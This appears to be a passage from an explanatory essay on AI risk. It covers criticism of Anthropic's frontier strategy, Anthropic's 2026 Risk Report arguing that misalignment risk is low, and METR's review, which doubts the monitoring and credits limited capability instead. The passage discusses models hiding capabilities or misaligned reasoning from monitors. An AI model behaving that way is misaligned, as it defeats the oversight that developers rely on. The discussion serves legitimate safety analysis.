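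Some decisions affect both takeoff speed and value alignment. Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for spending heavily on speeding up AI research and for giving up unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. In October 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by defending the company's strategy of showing that advanced AI can be built responsibly, so that other companies feel pressure to do the same. He argued that this works far better if Anthropic is at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out both the criticisms and the reply.

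In the example, such a strategy would reduce the total risk if it lowered the chance of misalignment from 50 to 40 per cent without raising the chance of a fast takeoff to 75 per cent or more. But nobody has reliable figures for either effect. Mowshowitz thinks people's opinion of Anthropic depends partly on how hard they think the problems are. The company's approach looks good if its methods can solve them, but the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond those methods.

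### Why is the risk low today?

Another approach is to ask what keeps people safe from existing models. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* gives several separate reasons to think the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities. Severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in all situations is very unlikely. If a model is misaligned only in some situations, Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm.

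Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

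The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also cited limited capability as one reason to doubt that Claude Opus 4 was hiding misaligned reasoning.

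If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, today's low risk is weak evidence that developers have solved alignment. It resembles the good behaviour of Yudkowsky's thief, who returns ten dollars. Limited capability protects people only until models become more capable, so the speed of AI progress determines how long that protection lasts. Alignment matters more once the protection is gone. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its argument that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.
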